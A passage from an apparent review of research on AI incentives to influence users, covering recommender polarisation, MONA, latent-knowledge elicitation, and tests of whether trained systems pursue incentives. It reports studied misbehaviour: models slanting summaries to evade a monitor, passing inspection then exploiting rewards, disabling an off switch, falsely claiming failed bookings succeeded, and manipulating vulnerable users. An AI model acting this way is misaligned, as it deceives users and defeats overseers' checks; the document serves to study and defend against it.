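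Scoring a system by a person's original preferences can even lead it to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his life still meets his original standard. His later preferences don't enter the score, so the assistant has no ICI on them, but every optimal policy changes them.

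Carroll and colleagues use a definition that is broader than the ICI and covers this case. Under their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The definition includes side effects, so it would also cover the second invented recommender.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a serious weakness. The most permissive scores everything by a person's final preferences, so a system can do anything as long as the person approves afterwards. In Bob's case, this objective rewards converting him even if the system acts only once. They see a resemblance to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it, when a flattering or misleading response may already have affected their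 judgement.

A more promising option is to score each moment by the preferences the person would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues link this approach to Farquhar and colleagues' method. It avoids some lock-in because it lets people change naturally. But it gives up the chance to help anyone develop better than they would have alone, and it doesn't solve the poet's problem, because without the assistant he would have kept his ambition.

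### Shorter horizons

Influence often reduces reward at first and increases it later, so designers might try training a system to maximize only near-term reward. Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon can help or do harm. It rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less rewarding, but it can also exclude the long-term losses caused by bad behaviour. Clickbait gets a click today and reduces users' trust in the service tomorrow, so a recommender trained to maximize only today's reward will choose it, while one trained over a longer horizon may not.

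The short-sighted training method in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) makes up for its short horizon with a human overseer's approval, which estimates how useful each action will be later. The system can still follow long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The frozen user model is a special case in which the designers drop the real reward and keep only the predicted one.

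The method was compared with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, with the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, had to write tests for a programming task and then write code that passed them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the task. It earned a high reward but did poorly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward but did better on those tests, because training no longer reinforced the first step for making the second one easy.

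In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced summaries that passed the monitor but still indicated nationality through their tone. When the researchers changed one applicant from Welsh to English and kept the finances identical, the summary became noticeably more negative. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

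The third setting was a grid in which a system could block a camera to collect a reward twice. Only systems with a long horizon blocked it. If the overseer's approval was noisy, a system needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, systems with some horizons did well without blocking the camera.

The approval must come from the overseer's judgement beforehand, not from what the action leads to. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the decision-maker read each summary, and the result of its decision was used as the approval score. The model learned to slant its summaries for the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. Requiring approval to be judged beforehand has the same purpose as Farquhar and colleagues' rule that a baseline must not depend on the action.

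MONA has no effect on cheating that is rewarded within a single step. In the invented recommender, polarising posts change users at once and earn 0.8 on the first day, compared with 0.5 for plain posts, so a short-sighted recommender still chooses them. If opinions instead took a day to change, polarising posts would earn 0.4 on the first day and 0.8 on each of the next two, a total of 2.0 against 1.5 for plain posts. An ordinary learner would then polarise its users, while a short-sighted one would choose plain posts because they earn more on the first day, unless its overseer approved of polarising users.

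The system also keeps an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions. And it misses good strategies that no overseer would recognise, such as the move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for present systems, and see it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. That advice dates from early 2025 and depends on how much harm a system could do undetected, which developers have to keep reassessing.

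### Asking the system what it is doing

Designers who can't observe users' opinions might ask the recommender about them. A capable recommender could have a better model of its users than its designers do, and if it answered honestly, the designers could penalise harmful changes in those opinions directly. Training a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe, is called eliciting latent knowledge.

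*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to show why this is difficult. Developers can reward only answers that seem right to the evaluator, so a system can do well either by saying what it believes or by predicting what the evaluator will believe. The paper gives the example of a system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect, with a human engineer checking the labels. If the training examples are easy enough that the engineer never makes a mistake, an honest system and one that predicts the engineer's beliefs give identical answers. Their answers differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see, where an honest answer would be most useful.

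They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable system will learn to predict the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or one that predicts the evaluator, so developers can't be certain of getting an honest one.

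The title is stronger than the second result justifies. That result applies only to training that does not favour any of the systems that perform equally well on the training examples, so it does not cover a method that examines a system's internal workings or favours honest systems for some other reason. The proof also gives no estimate of how often training goes wrong. The paper makes the problem easier than it really is by assuming that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that the evaluator has an accurate model of how the world works. For the first result, Friedl and colleagues also assume that an answer affects nothing except the score. This excludes a recommender whose designers act on its answers, which is the case performative prediction deals with.

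A more general lemma in the same paper shows that if two objectives reward the same behaviour throughout training, a system may learn either one. Suppose designers train the recommender in a simulator whose users never change their minds. The same posts then maximise both predicted and real clicks, so a system that has learned to pursue real clicks looks safe. When it is used with people whose opinions can change, it polarises them. Redesigning a score to remove an incentive therefore removes one reason for a system to learn the unwanted behaviour, but doesn't determine what the system learns.

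### Removing the incentive or penalising the change

Designers can instead penalise the harm. The earlier penalty of 0.4 for each polarised user works for both invented recommenders, including the second, which could still polarise everyone as a side effect under the path-specific objective. When a state isn't robust to side effects and designers can measure the harm, a penalty protects people better than a path-specific objective.

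But the designers have to measure opinions and decide how heavily to penalise changes in them. In this example any penalty below 0.3 has no effect. They also have to decide which changes are bad, which is the judgement that made opinions delicate in the first place. Penalising every change avoids that judgement but rewards the system for preventing changes it didn't cause. A recommender might hide a good article that would have led a user to reconsider. Farquhar and colleagues stress that they aim to make the system indifferent to its own influence on the delicate state, not to hold that state constant or make the system avoid affecting it.

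Carroll and colleagues examine a stricter rule, which allows only policies that leave people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. They also propose allowing influence when every version of the person, before and after any possible change, would consider the result at least as good as inaction. This permits some clearly welcome changes, but it rules out a policy if even one version disagrees, and in Bob's case inaction is again the only option allowed.

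Inaction is a poor result for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use these systems to change. Someone might ask an assistant to help her eat well and refuse her future requests for fast food. She wants the assistant to influence her, but may resent that influence when she later places an order. No baseline settles which request the assistant should respect. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best behaviour will cover such cases, though they observe that people help one another acceptably without one.

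A path-specific objective can allow some wanted influence because the designers choose which variables to treat as delicate. A tutoring system could be rewarded for improving what a student knows, while the designers treat the student's attachment to the system as delicate. The system would then teach as well as it could but gain nothing by making the student dependent on it. The designers must decide in advance that it is acceptable to influence knowledge but not attachment, and they must estimate the two separately, which is much easier for a mathematics tutor than for a therapist.

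## Testing whether a trained system follows the incentive

Changing a system's objective changes which policy scores best, but training may not find that policy, so designers still need to check what the trained system does. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's score. They call it *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance would explain. The incentive is *pursued* if the trained system behaves that way.

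A classifier would score better if it memorised the answers to its test set, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test set away from the learner. Similarly, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, though a learner that sees only the immediate result of each recommendation won't discover it. But as with forecasters, a company that keeps the most accurate of several deployed recommenders may favour one that drove those users away. Even a learner that could discover the incentive may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't work out which posts make people leave.

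The graphical tests show only whether an incentive can be present, so researchers have to watch a system to see whether it pursues one. Even when an incentive is present, a system may ignore it because the incentive is hidden from it or because the system is not yet good enough to act on it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

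### Two small tests

In the first test, a learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that both average 0, and its loss is the squared error. In any single round, the best forecast for both is 0. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the first number's variance from the next round, so it can reduce total error over time if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training reduces only the present error, so it should push both forecasts towards 0.

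The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own past self.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating gives an average reward of 0, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. However, the designers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect, and it passes the test if it does. Cooperation represents the kind of slow influence that a short horizon is meant to prevent, such as showing users posts they dislike today so that they click more tomorrow.

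Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which regularly replaced the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed both tests, even though the scores and each learner's short-sighted training rule had not changed. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and selection then copies it.

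One of the two mechanisms the paper proposes is that selection covers a longer period than the learner does. If selection happens every ten steps, a cooperating learner has already benefited by the time it is compared with the others. To isolate this mechanism, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer process that adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

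Population-based training produced cooperation even when selection happened at every step, so selection on rewards over several steps can't fully explain it. The other mechanism is a correlation between a learner's current policy and its past actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and is now receiving the reward for that. On any single step, a steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector earns −0.5, so selection can favour cooperators even when it is based only on the current step's reward.

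Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, can make the same mistake without any selection. In this test it keeps an average of each action's rewards and usually takes the action with the higher average. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the system would defect. But a system that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 on every further step, so its average for defecting soon falls. With no weight on future rewards, Q-learning kept cooperating on about 80 to 90 per cent of steps in 3 of 5 runs, and it mostly cooperated in 10 of the full set of 30.

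Those failures occurred only when the researchers gave the system an invented memory of losing 0.5 by defecting and began each run as if it had just cooperated. Without this contrived set-up, it always learned to defect. The result shows that the failure is possible, but gives little evidence of how common it is.

The Q-learner's behavior also exposes a gap in the graphical tests. In a single-step diagram, the previous action comes before the decision, so no path leads from the decision to that action, and there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The Q-learner still behaves as if cooperating now could improve what it did a step ago, because it treats a correlation as an effect.

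### Rotating learners, and a simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the one that cooperated gains no advantage in selection. Context swapping reduced failures in both small tests to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

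The researchers then turned to the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. In the original version, the networks learned to predict which article a user would pick. The researchers ran 20 trials with selection on accuracy and 20 without, using populations of 20. With selection, accuracy rose faster, users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. One type of user usually came to dominate within a few hundred steps.

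Better learning alone could explain some of this, since more accurate recommenders shift interests faster in this simulation anyway. It is therefore more useful to compare recommenders with equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused less shift than the others below 60 per cent accuracy but more above it, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could act on the incentive. A test on a weak system could therefore miss an incentive that a stronger system would follow under the same training.

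The simulation is crude. The pattern depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each type of user, and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests did.

Context swapping didn't work here. The copies of the user population diverged, so behaviour that suited one copy no longer suited the next. Swapping slowed learning when there was no selection and did not significantly affect the shift when there was selection.

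### The same world, different diagrams

The choice of learning algorithm can matter even without an outer selection process. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied systems whose chosen actions aren't always carried out, for example because a supervisor overrides them.

In the main experiment, a system chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the real task, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. Whenever the system enters the real task, a supervisor checks whether the system's policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the system loses 3.

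The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
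| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor stops it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes it honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

A system that chose the real task and was always honest would average 1.8. Only the system trained with evolution strategies averages more, because it behaves well when the supervisor is checking and exploits the flaw when the supervisor is not.

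The algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of later steps. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will go through, so it never accounts for the supervisor. Virtual Sarsa makes a similar assumption about the action its own policy would pick. Empirical Sarsa uses the action taken after any override, so it learns that the real task goes badly, but it still doesn't account for a possible override when choosing its current action. Evolution strategies compares whole policies by their total reward, so it favors any behavior that increases that total.

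Langlois and Everitt describe each result with an influence diagram. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa act as if they were optimising a diagram in which nobody can modify an action, which leaves no incentive to evade the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to steer towards situations with less oversight. Evolution strategies has the same incentive, and also an incentive to shape its policy to pass inspection.

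An analyst who drew only the true diagram would correctly find that evading the supervisor increases reward, but would wrongly predict that Q-learning does it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they exploit the flaw openly, so the supervisor can see that the reward is wrong.

Ignoring overrides can also be harmful. In two other small environments, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone in one but drank whisky in the other, which made most of their later actions random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Designers could get the good behaviour in both cases by treating the off switch as an override and the whisky's effects as part of the environment. All these results come from tiny environments, and the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover only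 learners that store a separate value for every situation and action.

### A recommender that polarises first

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system with a long horizon to give each simulated user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Left-wing and right-wing users became more likely to click on content from their own side after seeing content from the other side. The researchers based this rule on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they stress that their version is greatly simplified.

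The system was trained with five users. The most left-wing one initially clicked on left-wing posts 40 per cent of the time and on each of the other kinds 10 per cent of the time. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. It then mostly showed right-wing posts for the second quarter, and left-wing posts for the rest. For right-wing users it did the reverse. It largely followed the centrist's existing preferences, since its posts couldn't usefully polarise that user. It used the same strategy with users who were not in the training set.

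The second quarter is good evidence that the system was using influence as a means. At first, each right-wing post shown to the most left-wing user gets on average 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing one would. A system that polarised people only by giving them what they already liked would not show this user right-wing posts.

A simple alternative policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards, but retraining kept producing the polarising policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, so their experiment doesn't show how often the larger, less reliable systems that companies use would find the best one.

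### Language models trained on approval

Language models learn from a different kind of score, such as a thumbs-up from the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on simulated ratings. In each round, the model held conversations, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The experiment used 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation.

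In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted to hear that. When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. It also learned to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although earlier safety training had made the model's behaviour almost entirely acceptable in most of the conversations.

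Some of these replies earn approval without changing the user. For example, a user who already wants to take drugs will give a thumbs-up to a reply that approves. In the fourth kind of conversation, which is closer to the invented recommender, a user is undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. The model's advice affects the user's decision, which affects later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, because users who took the action always had a good experience.

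They also tested whether the model would single out vulnerable users. In the therapy chats, they made as few as 2 per cent of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The comparison is useful because a general loss of good behaviour would have affected both groups. However, the prompts described vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. These cues were clear, and real users may be harder to tell apart.

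The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on common safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety evaluations. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model's written reasoning was also unreliable, because after training it tended to justify whatever had earned high ratings.

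### How much of its ability a model uses

A language model that doesn't influence people may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates the two:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀).

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R\* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's skill at measuring blocks would allow 17 cm. Its towers average 16 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

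To estimate R\*, the researchers tested each skill separately. They asked a model to work out a block's height from noisy measurements and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 builds by a model that made errors of that size but always picked the pair that looked tallest. Other tasks involved splitting blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant text.

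The tests, run in spring 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. The results don't cover reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, and developers have since released much more capable systems.

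The measure also depends on testing every skill the task needs. If the separate tests leave one out, R\* will be too high and the model will look less committed than it is. The goal in these tests also comes from the prompt, whereas the incentives in a causal influence diagram come from the score used in training. A model could work hard on every task it receives without pursuing high ratings for their own sake.

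*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that consistent failure may reflect inability. It combines behavioural tests with probes, which check whether information about the goal can be read from a model's internal activity. The agent coped well when the environment changed without becoming harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. A recommender might likewise change which posts it recommends in response to a test's wording, and designers could mistake this for a response to the incentive.

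### Changing the incentive and measuring the response

Another approach is to vary an incentive and measure how much difference it makes. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, preprint, November 2026) proposes a measure called incentive elasticity for AI assistants that work for someone over a long period. It is the percentage change in return on investment (the value of completed tasks divided by their cost) divided by the percentage change in a "lever" such as the assistant's bonus, permissions or computing budget. To estimate it, an operator changes one lever, typically by 25 per cent, for a random share of tasks and holds the other levers fixed.

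In Su's simulation, cutting the assistant's permissions from an average level of 3.6 to 1 reduced the return by 75 per cent, an elasticity of about 1. Raising the bonus from 0.50 to 0.75 gave an elasticity of 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Random assignment is a good idea, but comparing financial returns doesn't measure how much the assistant's behaviour changes. An assistant with fewer permissions completes fewer tasks even if it makes the same choices, and extra computing can lower the return simply because it costs more. To learn about incentives, an operator would have to record the assistant's choices as well as their financial results.

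Su also ran 240 trials with two real language models on 60 tasks. Telling a model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. It succeeded on 90 per cent of tasks with a neutral prompt and 87 per cent with the persuasive one, a difference of two tasks. Giving valuable tasks to a more expensive model with a larger computing budget, and allowing a retry after failure, raised success to 100 per cent. This improvement reflects ability, since a different model did much of the work.

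The first result does not rule out a modest effect in either direction, because each condition had only one run per task and three of the four kinds of task were so easy that there was little room for improvement. The result also concerns only finished models. In Kenton and colleagues' account of agents, the training process adapts to incentives, so a model's response to a promise in its prompt reveals little about what training on a different score would produce.

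### Which runs to compare

To find out whether a recommender changes opinions in order to get clicks, designers need to know what the same training would have produced if changing opinions had been impossible. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this comparison to define user tampering. In their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

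In a simulator, designers can turn this definition into a test with three steps:

1. Train the recommender as usual, including any stage at which the company compares versions and keeps the best.
2. Train it again from the beginning with the same settings, but with users whose opinions the posts can't change.
3. Freeze both policies, run each on users whose opinions can change, and compare how many people each one polarises.

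If the first policy polarises more people than the second, the system learned to use that extra influence as a means of earning reward. Any polarisation the second policy causes is a side effect, because nothing in its training could have rewarded polarisation. The table applies the test to the two invented recommenders, assuming that training finds the best policy. The last row adds the earlier penalty of 0.4 for each polarised user.

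| Recommender | Policy from ordinary training | Policy from training with fixed opinions | Users polarised in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Polarising posts | Plain posts | All, compared with none |
| Second | Polarising posts | Polarising posts | All in both cases |
| Second, with the penalty | Plain posts | Polarising posts | None, compared with all |

The last row shows why the third step is needed. The two policies differ, so this would count as tampering under the definition, even though the recommender has learned to avoid polarising people.

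Testing a finished recommender on users with fixed opinions would not be enough, because it can't adapt to them. Making users' opinions only slightly harder to change may not be enough either. Suppose polarising posts change the first recommender's users with probability k. These posts get 0.4 + 0.4k clicks, while plain posts get 0.5, so the best policy changes only when k falls below 0.25. Halving k from 1 to 0.5 would not change which posts the recommender chooses, and designers might wrongly conclude that changing opinions had nothing to do with the choice.

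If the test shows that the system uses influence as a means, designers can find the cause with further runs. They can remove the selection stage, shorten the horizon or rotate learners between groups of users, changing one thing at a time.

If the test finds nothing, the incentive may still be present. Designers should check that the learner was capable of exploiting it, by adding an easy and obvious way to benefit from influence and seeing whether the learner uses it. If it doesn't, the original result is little evidence that the incentive is absent. Even if it does, the result applies only to systems of about that ability, since the extra shift in Krueger and colleagues' simulation appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy.

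The number of training runs also matters. If a behaviour appears in a third of runs, as cooperation did with Q-learning, it will be absent from all five runs of a five-run test 13 per cent of the time. Even if it appears in none of 30 runs, its true rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

Averages over users can also hide the problem. If only 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Designers therefore need to recruit or simulate vulnerable users and report the results for that group separately.
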